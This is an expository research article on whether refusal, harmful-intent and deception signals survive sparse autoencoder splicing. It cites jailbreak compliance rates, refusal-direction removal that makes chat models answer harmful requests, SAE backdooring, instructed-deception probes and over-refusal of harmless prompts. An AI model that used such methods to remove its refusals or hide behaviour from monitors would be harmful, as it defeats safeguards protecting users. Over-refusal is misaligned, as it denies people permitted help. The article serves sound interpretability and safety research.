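# Do refusal, harmful-intent detection and deception signals survive when a model's activations are replaced by sparse autoencoder features?

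## What does it mean to replace activations with sparse autoencoder features, and how is survival tested?

Large language models such as Google's Gemma and Anthropic's Claude write text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To choose each token, a model passes long lists of numbers through a stack of layers. The list it computes for one token at one layer is called an activation, and people can't tell what it means by reading the numbers. Interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside these models, often use sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to make sense of activations. An SAE is a small network that rewrites an activation as a short list of active features. People can label many of these features with a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge or a security hole in a piece of code.

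Replacing activations with SAE features always loses some information. The loss hardly matters for many purposes, but it worries safety researchers. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and some hope to monitor a model's internals for signs that a user means harm or that the model is deceiving someone. If an SAE drops the part of the activation that carries such a signal, a person who inspects only the features will get a readable description of the model that omits the signal. Researchers have tested for this kind of loss in several ways that sound alike but measure different things.

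### From activations to features

A transformer, the architecture behind these models, keeps a running vector for each token, called the residual stream. Each layer reads from this vector and adds its output back. In Gemma 2 9B, an open model with about 9 billion parameters, the vector holds 3,584 numbers. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, a large public collection of SAEs for the Gemma 2 models, describe the residual stream as the bottleneck through which earlier layers communicate with all later ones. A single layer typically contributes only a small fraction of the total, so even a large error in its output makes only a small error in the stream, while a large error in the stream itself seriously harms the model's performance.

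The SAE's placement therefore matters. If an experimenter replaces the output of one layer, most of the information bypasses the replacement. If they replace the residual stream at every token position, everything the later layers use has to pass through the SAE.

The SAE works in two steps. An encoder turns the activation x into a list of feature activations z:

z = f(W_enc x + b_enc)

W_enc is a matrix and b_enc a vector that the SAE learns in training, and f is a function that sets most of the entries to zero. The list z has one entry per feature and is much longer than x. The smallest Gemma Scope SAEs have about 16,000 features and the largest about a million. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with up to 34 million features on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, with fewer than 300 features active on an average token.

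A decoder then builds an approximation of the original activation, the reconstruction x̂:

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

Each column of W_dec is a direction in the model's activation space. If d_i is the column for feature i, the reconstruction is the sum of z_i d_i over all features, plus the constant b_dec. A feature is one entry of z together with its direction d_i. Many papers use the term "latent" instead, to distinguish the SAE's units from any concepts the model itself may use.

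SAEs are trained to reconstruct the original activations with few active features, and designs differ in how they keep that number low. The classic design sets negative entries to zero and adds a penalty on the sum of the feature activations. TopK SAEs keep only the k largest entries. JumpReLU SAEs, the kind in Gemma Scope, learn a threshold for each feature and zero everything below it. The average number of active features per token is called the L0. It can vary widely even among SAEs for the same layer of the same model. For layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, there are published SAEs with an L0 of 11, 310, and several values in between.

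A higher L0 usually gives a better reconstruction but a longer, messier description. Even a perfect reconstruction would not be enough. In *SAEBench*, which presents a suite of eight tests for SAEs, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) point out that an SAE with unlimited features could in theory reconstruct everything with a single active feature per token and explain nothing. It could do this by keeping a separate feature for every activation it meets.

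The training objective makes no reference to refusal, harm or deception. It counts the squared size of the error and takes no account of what the error contains. What is left over after reconstruction is the reconstruction error e, and by definition

x = x̂ + e

This identity holds for any SAE, even a bad one. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) found that the error e made up 1–15% of the variance of the activations in its SAEs for Pythia-70M, a very small research model. No feature represents e, so the feature list doesn't show what e contains.

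### Splicing and error-preserving intervention

Splicing an SAE into a model means running the model with x̂ in place of x. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders* (Saiyed, Sadiekh and Agarwal, 2026) describes the procedure formally. The model's early layers compute the activation as usual, the SAE encodes and decodes it, and all later layers run on the result. The model's weights do not change. Splicing removes the error e, including any information in it that the model's behaviour depended on.

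Many well-known SAE experiments do something else. They edit some features, changing z to z′, and then add the original error back. The later layers receive

W_dec z′ + b_dec + e = x + W_dec (z′ − z)

The right-hand side follows from the identity above and shows that the model runs on its original activation plus a shift along the directions of the edited features. The SAE supplies only the directions and size of that shift. With no edit, z′ equals z, so the last term vanishes and the model runs exactly as it would without the SAE.

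Two common edits are clamping and ablation. Clamping sets a feature to a chosen value c, which in this setting means adding (c − z_i) d_i to the activation. Ablation removes a feature's contribution by subtracting z_i d_i. Some researchers subtract that term directly from the residual stream without mentioning the reconstruction error, but their experiments still preserve it.

In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) explain that after clamping a feature, the experimenter can either pass on the edited reconstruction alone or add the error back. They add it back in their main experiments. This is sensible for steering a model without damaging it, but such an experiment cannot show whether refusal survives splicing. Even if an SAE were so poor that the whole refusal signal was in the error e, the model with no feature clamped would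 still refuse at its usual rate, because adding e back would leave its activations unchanged.

An experimenter who passes on only the edited reconstruction both replaces the original activations and edits the reconstruction. To separate the effects of these two changes, the experimenter needs to compare the result with that of a model running on the unedited reconstruction.

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses "splice" for the version that keeps the error term e, while other papers use it only for the version that drops it. The safest way to tell which version a paper means is to check whether its formula for the next layer's input includes e. From here on, "splicing" means the version without the error term.

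### Refusal, harmful intent and deception

Refusal is a behavior in which a model declines a request, often with an apology and a stock phrase about being unable to help. To measure it, researchers give the model a set of harmful prompts and have a judge, usually another model, score the answers. The share of prompts that get a harmful answer is the harmful compliance rate, which many papers call the attack success rate.

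The choice of judge can greatly change the measured rate of harmful compliance. Saiyed and colleagues gave unmodified models a set of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusal training. The average harmful compliance rate was 23% according to one classifier, 45% according to another, and roughly 96% according to a search for refusal phrases. A phrase search counts every answer without a stock refusal as a successful attack, even if the answer is harmless or garbled. Rates from different papers are therefore hard to compare unless the papers use the same judge.

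Harmful intent is a property of the request, whether or not the model refuses. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025), in a research update from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, built a data set for detecting harmful intent separately from refusal. They labelled harmful prompts "harmful" even when a jailbreak made the model comply. They also took dangerous-sounding requests and made them harmless by adding an instruction, such as asking only for the number of words in the text. A detector that had only learned to predict refusal or spot alarming words would do badly on this data set.

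Deception is harder to define. Ordinarily, a model deceives when it tries to make someone believe something that its own internal state represents as false. Most experiments test something simpler. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) instructs the model to answer incorrectly, then gives it a factual statement to label True or False. This produces clean data, but the model is following an instruction, not trying to mislead anyone. A feature may also respond to any text about lying, including a detective novel. When Templeton and colleagues reported features for deception and power-seeking in Claude 3 Sonnet, they warned against reading too much into the existence of such features, since a model can represent lying without lying itself.

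### Three tests of survival

In **the splicing test**, the experimenter runs the model on the SAE's reconstruction and checks whether the behaviour persists, for example by comparing the refusal rate on harmful prompts with and without the SAE. This is the most direct test of whether the features carry enough information for the model to keep behaving as it did, but it has two complications.

Splicing damages models in general, sometimes severely. OpenAI's *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) reports that putting an SAE with 16 million features into GPT-4 reduced the model's predictions to the level of one with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. A spliced model that stops refusing may therefore have lost something specific to refusal, or it may have become worse at everything. Damage can also make a model look safer than it is, because a model that produces nonsense will have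 a low harmful compliance rate. A good experiment also reports how the spliced model does on ordinary tasks and harmless prompts.

The other complication is that later layers can restore what the reconstruction loses. If the reconstruction loses the model's internal refusal signal but keeps the content of the request, the layers after the SAE may compute again that the request is dangerous. Continued refusal therefore shows that the reconstruction kept enough information for the model to refuse, but not that it kept any particular component.

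In the **readout test**, researchers check whether they can still extract the information from the features. They usually use a probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's internals to predict a label such as "harmful request". A dense linear probe takes a weighted sum of all the coordinates of the raw activation. An SAE probe uses feature activations instead, often only k of them (a k-sparse probe). Karvonen and colleagues pick the k features whose average activation differs most between positive and negative examples, then train a linear classifier on those.

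Researchers can also train a probe on the reconstruction x̂. Because the decoder is linear, any weighted sum of the coordinates of x̂ is a weighted sum of the feature activations plus a constant. A linear probe on the full set of features can therefore detect anything that a linear probe on the reconstruction can, but a probe limited to five features may not be able to.

The type of probe affects how to interpret a failure. If a dense probe works on the raw activation but a well-trained one fails on the reconstruction, the SAE has lost information, at least in the form that linear probes use. If only a k-sparse probe fails, the information may simply be spread over more than k features. Marks, who led *Sparse Feature Circuits*, made a related objection to the Google DeepMind work, saying he would not expect sparse probes to generalise much better than dense ones even if an SAE broke activations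 down perfectly. On this view, poor results from sparse probes are weak evidence that an SAE has lost information. The Google DeepMind team replied that people care about detecting harmful intent, and that a clear gap between SAEs and ordinary probes counts against SAEs whatever its cause. Both points seem right to me, since Marks was addressing what an SAE loses and the team was addressing whether it is useful.

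Probes can also succeed by detecting something other than the intended concept. In an early version of their data, Smith and colleagues noticed that only the harmless examples contained questions, while the harmful ones were all instructions, so a feature that responded to question marks separated the two sets very well. Researchers therefore value out-of-distribution tests, in which they score the probe on kinds of data absent from its training set.

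In the **control test**, the experimenter clamps or ablates a few features to see whether they govern the model's behaviour. Clamping a feature to a high value can show that it is enough to produce a behaviour, while ablating it tests whether the model needs it. Karvonen and colleagues regard ablation as the stronger evidence that a small group of features contains a concept. Steering a few key features can change what a model does even when the concept is spread across many, whereas zeroing a group removes the concept's influence completely only if the group contains all of it. Most control experiments preserve the reconstruction error.

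These three approaches can give different answers in practice. The clearest example of features controlling a behavior without being enough to preserve it comes from grammar. Marks and colleagues studied how Pythia-70M makes verbs agree with their subjects. Ablating only a few features eliminated the model's performance on the task, even with all the reconstruction errors left in place. But removing those errors from the residual stream severely disrupted the model and limited how well it could perform. Pythia-70M is tiny, and subject-verb agreement is very different from refusing a harmful request, but the distinction between control and survival applies to both tasks.

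Tiwari and colleagues also show that the features most aligned with a probe can differ from those that most affect the model's answer. Using a truth probe for Gemma 2 9B in the instructed-deception setting, they ranked an SAE's 16,384 features by how closely each feature's direction aligned with the probe, and separately by how sensitive the model's True/False answer was to the feature. Only 12 features appeared in the top 100 of both lists. They then ablated groups of features by subtracting them from the activations, which left the SAE's reconstruction error in place. Removing 16 features that ranked highly on both lists flipped 13% of answers, and removing 54 flipped 27%. Removing features that ranked highly only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%.

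The gap was narrower on held-out data, at 12% against 8.5%. The flips also did not make the model honest, since at the 16-feature setting 86 answers changed from True to False and only 4 changed from False to True. When the team chose features by both their activity and their alignment with the probe, ablating them flipped 17.6% of answers. So the probe did contain useful causal information, but one could not find it by looking at the probe's weights alone.

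Readout can also succeed where splicing fails. Suppose refusal normally depends on a component of length 10, and the SAE shrinks it to length 2 on harmful prompts and leaves it at zero on harmless ones. A probe can learn a larger weight and still tell the prompts apart perfectly. But the weights in the model's later layers are fixed and suited to a component of length 10, so the model may well fail to refuse.

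Finally, a behaviour can survive splicing even if no small set of features controls it. If 2,000 features each carry a small part of the refusal signal, the reconstruction may be good enough for the model to refuse as before. But a researcher looking for a few features that control refusal would find none, and a probe limited to five features might also do poorly.

### What the usual quality scores can hide

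Researchers rarely run any of these tests when they release an SAE. They report general scores for how good the reconstruction is. The simplest is explained variance:

explained variance = 1 − (average of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (average of ‖x − x̄‖²)

where x̄ is the mean activation. A score of 1 means a perfect reconstruction, and 0 means that the SAE does no better than always guessing the mean. Some papers report the complement, the fraction of variance unexplained.

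The other common score depends on the model's predictions. Cross-entropy loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token. It is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, and its unit is the nat. Write H_orig for the loss of the intact model, H_sae for the loss after splicing, and H_zero for the loss when the experimenter replaces the activation with zeros. Then

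loss recovered = (H_zero − H_sae) / (H_zero − H_orig)

A value of 1 means that the spliced model predicts as well as the original. A value of 0 means that using the SAE is no better than replacing the activations with zeros, and *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that a negative value means it is worse.

Such scores take little compute and are steady. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) found that only seven of 34 benchmark metrics could reliably separate differences between SAE variants from training noise, and four of the seven were the core reconstruction metrics. But collecting more scores of the same type adds little assurance. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026), mean squared error ranked SAEs almost identically to explained variance and to cosine similarity, which measures whether two vectors point the same way. Karvonen and colleagues call the trade-off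 between sparsity and fidelity "necessary but not sufficient" for judging an SAE. Two small calculations show that a good score can fall far short of a safety guarantee.

**Example (a): explained variance.** Suppose a harmful request produces an activation of length 100, measured from the mean, and refusal depends on a component of length 10 at right angles to the rest. (This component might lie along the refusal direction, the difference between mean activations on harmful and harmless instructions.) The component's squared length is 100, which is 1% of the activation's squared length of 10,000. A reconstruction that dropped only this component would therefore score 99% on explained variance.

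Published SAEs often miss far more than 1%. The SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet explained at least 65% of the variance, and the SAE that Tiwari and colleagues used had a normalised squared error of 0.21. At least half of the refusal component is guaranteed to survive, whatever the error's direction, only if the error is no longer than 5. The squared error would then be at most 0.25% of the activation's squared length, which corresponds to a score of at least 99.75%.

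This is the worst case. An error of length 10 pointing in a random direction in a space of 3,584 dimensions would typically have a component of only about 0.17 along any one direction (10 divided by the square root of 3,584), and refusal would barely change. The score alone is therefore consistent with anything from no loss to total loss, so one has to measure whether the error falls on the directions that safety depends on.

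An SAE can score very well on explained variance and still lose much of the content in the activations. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, studied activations in which a few values are far larger than the rest. In Qwen-2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, about 99.9% of the variance lay along a single direction. Their SAEs reproduced that direction almost exactly and so explained 99.96% of the total variance, but they missed 33% of the variance outside it. That remaining variance was only about 0.11% of the total, so missing a third of it lowered the score by only about 0.04 percentage points.

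Qwen was the extreme case. For Gemma Scope 2, a later public collection of SAEs, the same correction roughly doubles the unexplained share, and some other SAEs normalise activations in a way that substantially reduces the problem. Delisle and Tan's result shows that a reader can learn very little from a figure like 99.96% without knowing how the variance is distributed. They did not test refusal, so the result does not show that a safety signal was lost.

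**Example (b): loss recovered.** Suppose that the intact model gives the first token of a refusal a probability of 0.95, and that after splicing the probability falls to 0.05. In practice this would be a disaster. O'Brien and colleagues observe that once a model has begun to comply with a harmful request, it rarely turns back to a refusal. The added loss on that token is

ln 0.95 − ln 0.05 = ln 19 ≈ 2.94 nats

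Now suppose that the refusal is part of a 200-token text and that the spliced model predicts the other 199 tokens as well as before. This is quite possible because the loss is calculated on a fixed text. When the model predicts the second token of the refusal, its input already includes the first, and continuing a refusal is easy. Averaged over the text, the added loss is 2.94 / 200, or about 0.015 nats. If the gap in loss between the intact model and the zeroed one is 8 nats, loss recovered drops by 0.015 / 8, or about 0.002, so a score of 0.990 would become 0.988.

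A change of this size would go unnoticed next to the loss that splicing normally adds. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) reports an added loss of 0.863 for the base version of Gemma 2 2B and 0.886 for the chat version, nearly sixty times the size of this change. Even an added loss of 0.863 would look good on the loss-recovered scale. With the same 8-nat gap, it gives a score of 0.89, because the baseline is a model whose activations have been wiped out.

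The example also assumes that the evaluation text contains a refusal, and it may contain none. Lieberum and colleagues computed their scores on text like Gemma's pretraining data, and the unlearning study used web pages. If one text in a thousand were a refusal of this kind, loss recovered would fall by about two millionths. The same failure would add 2.94 nats to the loss if it were measured only on the first token of the model's replies to harmful requests.

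## Does a model still refuse when its activations pass through a sparse autoencoder?

Almost nobody has published a test of refusal with an SAE spliced into the model. The main evidence comes from Saiyed and colleagues, who studied whether an SAE makes a model harder to attack. They inserted a pretrained SAE into the residual stream at one layer of each of six open models. For comparison, they also gave the models plain harmful requests, with no attack added, both with and without the SAE. These comparison runs are the closest published test of whether refusal survives splicing.

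Each model received about 218 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public benchmark. The table gives each model's harmful compliance rate, with standard errors after the ± signs.

| Model | SAE layer | Intact model | Spliced model | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 12 | 13.8% ± 2.3 | 8.3% ± 1.9 | −5.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 19 | 29.6% ± 3.1 | 1.8% ± 0.9 | −27.8 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 34 | 52.8% ± 3.4 | 33.5% ± 3.2 | −19.3 |
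| Llama 3.1 8B | 19 | 18.8% ± 2.7 | 26.1% ± 3.0 | +7.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50 | 21.6% ± 2.8 | 10.1% ± 2.0 | −11.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 16 | 48.6% ± 3.4 | 16.1% ± 2.5 | −32.5 |

Harmful compliance fell in five of the six models and rose in Llama 8B, and the average fell from 30.9% to 16.0%. If we treat the two runs as independent samples, the changes for Gemma 9B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B and Mistral 7B are three to nine times their standard errors. The changes for Gemma 2B and Llama 8B are only about 1.8 times theirs and could be chance. Llama 8B gave about 16 more harmful answers, 57 instead of 41. A paired comparison would be more sensitive because both runs used the same requests, but it needs results for each request, and the paper gives only totals.

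Attacks optimised against the models also succeeded less often, on the whole, after splicing. Saiyed and colleagues conclude that SAEs can serve as lightweight defences. But the rates in the table measure how often the models gave harmful answers, not how often they refused, so they can't show that refusal survives the reconstruction or gets stronger.

### Fewer harmful answers without more refusals

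A model can respond to a harmful request by complying, refusing, writing something harmless that isn't a refusal, or producing gibberish. When harmful compliance drops from 29.6% to 1.8% in Gemma 9B, the other three outcomes together gain 27.8 points, but the drop alone doesn't show how that gain is divided among them. Refusals could account for all of it, or they could have become rarer.

Steering with SAE features can reduce harmful answers without increasing refusals. *REINS* (Ding, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of using SAE features to make a model refuse, and scored harmful answers, refusals, gibberish and other harmless answers separately. Its main model was Qwen3.5-4B-Base, and its prompts hid harmful requests inside plausible tasks, such as running a crowdfunding campaign for a film. One existing method, which amplifies refusal features, cut harmful answers from 90.3%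 to 65.0%, but refusals also fell, from 3.7% to 2.3%. Gibberish rose from 0.3% to 19.0%, which accounted for about three quarters of the drop in harmful answers, and other harmless answers rose from 5.7% to 13.7%.

Ding and colleagues steered a model rather than splicing an SAE into it, so their numbers can't be used to estimate how often splicing produces gibberish. But an SAE that reconstructs activations poorly also pushes a model into states that never occurred in training, and there is no reason to expect the harmful compliance rate to be more reliable in that case.

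Saiyed and colleagues did not sort the answers to the plain requests in this way. They used three judges (HarmBench's own classifier, a second classifier called WildGuard, and the search for refusal phrases) but do not specify which one produced the rates in the table above. It was probably one of the classifiers, since the paper defines a successful attack as a harmful output. Both classifiers would normally label gibberish as safe.

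They report all three for a separate set of 1,500 jailbreak prompts, the one on which the judges disagreed widely. These prompts aren't plain requests, but they allow a rough check on whether refusals went up when harmful answers went down. The table inverts the phrase-search result to show the share of answers that contained a refusal phrase.

| Judge and what it counts | Intact models | Spliced models |
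|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier: harmful answers | 23.2% | 16.0% |
| WildGuard classifier: harmful answers | 44.8% | 41.4% |
| Phrase search: stock refusals | 4.0% | 3.1% |

Harmful answers fell by about 7 points, as measured by the HarmBench classifier, but refusals did not increase. The average share of stock refusals fell slightly and the median rose slightly, from 0.8% to 1.3%, so the share probably didn't change.

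As harmful answers fell after splicing, answers that were neither harmful nor a recognisable refusal rose by at least 4 percentage points. Before splicing, the HarmBench classifier marked 23.2% of answers as harmful, and 4.0% contained a refusal phrase. An answer can be both, since a model can apologise and then comply. The share that was neither was therefore between 72.8% (if no answer was both) and 76.8% (if every answer with a refusal phrase was also harmful). After splicing, the same calculation gives a range of 80.9% to 84.0%. These answers could be vague, off-topic, incoherent, or refusals in words that the phrase list misses.

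This evidence is fairly weak. The 95% confidence intervals extend about 7 points on each side for both classifiers, and the intervals before and after splicing overlap, even for the HarmBench classifier. Because the intact models also refused almost none of these prompts, the result can't show whether refusal survives splicing, though it does count against the idea that splicing makes models refuse more.

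The one rise among the plain requests is easier to interpret than the five falls, because general damage should make a model's answers less useful and so lower its harmful compliance. If splicing made Llama 8B give more harmful answers, the model must have answered some requests it had previously declined or dodged, and done so well enough for the judge to rate the answers harmful. If splicing also spoiled some of its answers, the true loss of refusal was greater than the 7.3 points in the table. The rise is only 1.8 standard errors, so we can't be confident that it is real. If it is, an SAE can lose part of what Llama 8B needs to refuse while keeping enough for it to answer.

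### Did the intact models refuse in the first place?

Testing whether refusal survives splicing requires a chat model, and ideally an SAE trained on that model's activations. Developers make a chat model by taking a base model, which has only learned to continue text, and training it further to follow instructions and decline dangerous ones.

Saiyed and colleagues do not say whether their Gemma and Mistral models were base models or chat models. The SAE names give some clues. All three Gemma SAEs have "pt" (pretrained) in their names, so they were trained on the activations of base models. The two Llama SAEs have "Inst" (instruct) in theirs, the usual label for a chat model. The Mistral SAE's name has no such label.

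If the Gemma models were base models, they had little trained refusal to lose, so the fall in harmful compliance must mostly have another cause. If they were chat models, the SAEs had learned to reconstruct the activations of a different model, one that rarely refuses. Those SAEs might accurately reconstruct the chat model's activations on text about chemistry or computer networks but not the activations it uses to refuse requests.

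The compliance rates of the intact models suggest that at least some of them had little or no refusal training. Gemma 27B complied with 52.8% of the plain requests and Mistral 7B with 48.6%. Chat models usually refuse openly harmful requests far more often. O'Brien and colleagues found that Phi-3 Mini refused 90.5% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest, a benchmark of short, straightforward questions, and that Llama 3.1 8B Instruct refused 96%. Ding and colleagues report that their Qwen base model wrote harmful continuations for roughly half of the prompts in HarmBench and two similar benchmarks, close to the rates for Gemma 27B and Mistral 7B. The comparison is loose because the prompts and judges differ, and a chat model with light safety training could also comply half the time.

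The two Llama models are the clearest cases because each probably matches its SAE. Both SAEs come from instruct models, and Saiyed and colleagues elsewhere call the smaller model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The rate rose by 7.3 points for Llama 8B and fell by 11.5 for Llama 70B, so their average barely changed, from 20.2% to 18.1%. The average of the other four models fell from 36.2% to 14.9%. Nearly all of the overall fall therefore comes from these four, and it is unclear whether they had any trained refusal to preserve or whether their SAEs suited them.

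Two models are too few to support a general conclusion about matched SAEs. The models also differ in size, and their SAEs sit at different depths, so either difference could explain why one rate rose and the other fell.

### The effect of depth

Splicing in the autoencoder at a late layer should harm refusal more than splicing it in at an early one, unless reconstructions are much better at late layers. The layers after the splice can restore some of what the reconstruction loses, and a late splice leaves fewer of them. The model may also have already formed its decision to refuse by then, in which case the reconstruction has to preserve that decision.

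Saiyed and colleagues moved the SAE to different layers in Gemma 9B and Llama 8B, but for plain requests they report the harmful compliance rate at only one layer per model. The rate was 12.2% with the SAE at layer 5 of Gemma 9B and 23.9% with it at layer 27 of Llama 8B. They describe both figures as side effects and write that early layers in Gemma "increase" harmful compliance.

Without an SAE, Gemma 9B complied with 29.6% of plain requests. The 12.2% rate with the early splice is less than half that, and is an increase only compared with splices at other layers, such as the middle splice at layer 19 in the main experiment, where the rate was 1.8%. The early splice left Gemma 9B closer to its original behaviour than the middle one did. This fits the idea that an early splice does less damage overall, but it doesn't show whether the model refused more, because the rate counts only harmful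 answers.

For Llama 8B, 23.9% is above the intact model's 18.8%. This fits the prediction that a late splice hurts refusal, but the difference is only about 1.3 standard errors. The rise was larger in the main experiment, where a different SAE at layer 19 gave 26.1%. Yet in the sweep, which used another collection of SAEs, Saiyed and colleagues describe layers 11 to 19 as causing minimal degradation. The same layer of the same model can thus look harmless with one SAE and worse than layer 27 with another. There are too few figures to separate the effect of depth from that of the particular SAE.

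### How much splicing damages ordinary abilities

A low harmful compliance rate would be much stronger evidence of refusal if the spliced models kept their other abilities. Saiyed and colleagues report no scores for knowledge, reasoning, fluency or ordinary text prediction with an SAE in place. They write that the splice at layer 20 of Gemma 9B preserves "clean behavior", but they base this only on harmful compliance on plain requests.

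Other researchers have measured damage ranging from almost none to severe in other models. O'Brien and colleagues found the least damage. To check their SAE, they ran Phi-3 Mini on the reconstruction alone, with no feature clamped, and they report the result in an appendix.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Intact Phi-3 Mini | On the reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects | 68.80% | 66.46% |
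| TruthfulQA | Resistance to popular misconceptions | 65.00% | 66.25% |
| GSM8K | Grade-school maths problems | 82.50% | 85.67% |

One score fell slightly and the other two rose. The GSM8K result is the most reassuring, because the model has to write out its working over many tokens and would rarely reach the right answer if it had become incoherent. Splicing therefore doesn't have to ruin a model, even with an SAE that allows only 32 active features per token.

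The conditions were favourable, though. O'Brien and colleagues trained SAEs at several layers and chose layer 6 of Phi-3 Mini's 32, where the training loss was far lower than at the others. They trained the SAE on about 2 billion tokens in the model's own chat format, mostly web text but also real conversations, jailbreaks and other safety data. A ready-made SAE trained on a middle layer of a base model has none of these advantages.

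In *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), inserting an SAE caused a larger drop, lowering the model's MMLU score from 49.3% to 44.2%. Guessing would score 25% because each question has four options, so the model lost about a fifth of its margin over guessing, compared with about a twentieth for Phi-3 Mini.

The most severe losses appear in *Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders* (Ahlers, Passon and colleagues, 2026), a study of how an attacker could hide malicious behaviour in an SAE. As a control, Ahlers, Passon and colleagues also inserted unmodified SAEs and had the models write short programs for 139 tasks from HumanEval, a benchmark that runs each program against a set of tests. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct passed 67.6% of the tasks without an SAE. When they inserted an SAE at each of its 32 layers in turn, the median pass rate across layers was 20.1%, with a range from 0% at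 the worst layer to 68.3% at the best.

This happened even though Ahlers and colleagues replaced fewer activations than usual. They started at the last token of the prompt, so later layers could still use the original activations for nearly the whole task description. In a test of refusal, the same design would leave most of the representation of the harmful request intact.

The other two models in the study held up better at the typical layer. Gemma 3 4B had a median pass rate of 66.2% (range 33.8% to 74.8%), and Qwen3 1.7B had a median of 63.7% (range 48.9% to 71.9%). A mismatch between base-model SAEs and chat models can't fully explain Llama's losses, because Qwen's SAEs also came from a base model. The Llama SAEs were much sparser, with about 33 active features per token where the study reports them, compared with 100 for Qwen and 116 to 139 for Gemma. That may partly explain the losses,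 but Phi-3 Mini kept its scores with only 32.

Loss recovered, the standard score based on next-token prediction, did not predict this. At the three Llama layers where Ahlers and colleagues report it, the SAEs recovered between 96% and 99%. At three Qwen layers they recovered only 22% to 77%, although Qwen wrote working programs far more often than Llama did at the typical layer. The two measurements used different text and replaced different tokens, so they needn't agree closely. Still, choosing SAEs by loss recovered would have favored those for Llama, the model that lost most of its ability to program.

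Llama 3.1 8B is also one of the six models in the refusal experiment, though with a different SAE. Nobody has reported how well any of the six SAEs preserves its model's abilities. If the spliced Gemma 9B kept its abilities as well as Phi-3 Mini did, its 1.8% would mean it had become much less willing to comply. If it lost as much ability as Llama did at the median layer of the programming test, the 1.8% could simply mean it could no longer write a useful answer to anything.

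### Why there is so little direct evidence

O'Brien and colleagues came close to testing whether a model still refuses when its activations are replaced by an unsteered SAE reconstruction, but they did not report refusal for that condition. The baseline in their refusal tables is the original model with no SAE. They had a chat model, an SAE trained on that model's own activations, and evidence that the model kept its abilities with the SAE spliced in. Their judges also classified whether answers were refusals, so a rise in gibberish would not automatically count as a rise in safety.

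In that baseline, the intact Phi-3 Mini refused 90.50% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest and 58.33% of those in WildGuard's test set, which includes many disguised requests. It also refused 21.60% of the safe prompts in XSTest and 6.03% of those in WildGuard's set. XSTest's safe prompts use alarming words in innocent questions, such as how to kill a Python process. Measuring the same four rates for the spliced model would largely settle the question for this model and layer. Refusal would have survived if the spliced model refused unsafe prompts as often as before and safe prompts no more often.

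Refusal rates for safe prompts matter because a model that refuses everything also scores well on harmful ones. An SAE might preserve the features that make a request look dangerous but lose the details that show it is harmless. The spliced model would then score very well on HarmBench but also refuse harmless requests, such as how to kill a computer program. Saiyed and colleagues report no refusal rates for harmless requests, and no published study appears to have measured over-refusal under pure splicing.

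Studies of refusal and SAEs are fairly common, but most add the reconstruction error back. For example, *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues, 2026) tested four chat models with public SAEs against 13 kinds of jailbreak, and measured safety, knowledge, instruction-following and fluency. The splicing experiment lacks these measurements. But the paper's method restores the error, so when no feature is shifted, the model is the same as the ordinary chat model.

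Saiyed and colleagues appear to have published the only study that compares responses to harmful requests before and after pure splicing, and on the plain requests they count harmful answers but not refusals. Such studies are rare because researchers with the right models, SAEs and benchmarks have usually been trying to change refusal, and pure splicing would have interfered with that.

All of their experiments also use one SAE at a time. Describing a whole model in terms of SAE features would require replacing activations at many layers, and the effect of that is hard to predict from single splices. *ReSAE* (2026) reports that replacing activations at four layers of Pythia-1.4B, a small research model, had an effect far from the sum of the four separate effects, especially with very sparse SAEs. One difficulty is that each SAE after the first has to encode activations that an earlier SAE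 has already changed, but it was trained to reconstruct clean ones.

*ReSAE* reports results on next-token prediction, not refusal, and Pythia models have not been trained to refuse. If each SAE slightly weakens the refusal signal, the signal could fade away after several SAEs. Alternatively, the layers between the SAEs could rebuild it each time from the content of the request. No published experiment appears to have tested these possibilities in a chat model.

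## How much of the refusal direction do SAE features capture?

In many chat models, one direction in the activations largely controls whether the model refuses. Researchers can find this direction without an SAE, then rebuild it from SAE features and measure how far the copy is from the original. They don't need to run a spliced model and judge its answers. This method tests one component of the activations, whereas a spliced model's refusal rate also reflects any other damage from splicing.

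### How researchers find the refusal direction

The method comes from Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They ran chat models on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded the residual stream at the tokens that the chat format places between the instruction and the answer. By then the model has processed the whole request but has not yet written anything. For each layer and token position, they computed

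r = (mean activation on harmful instructions) − (mean activation on harmless instructions)

This gives many candidate directions, and they used 32 further instructions of each kind to pick one. A good candidate stops refusals when removed, causes them when added, and has little other effect on the model. Removing a direction r means subtracting each activation's component along r, at every layer and token. Adding it means shifting the activations by r at the layer r came from.

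Arditi and colleagues removed and added the refusal direction r in 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. Removing r made the models answer harmful requests that they would normally refuse. On HarmBench, it raised Qwen 7B's harmful compliance rate from 7.0% to 79.2%. Adding r made the models refuse harmless requests. For example, Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga can be dangerous.

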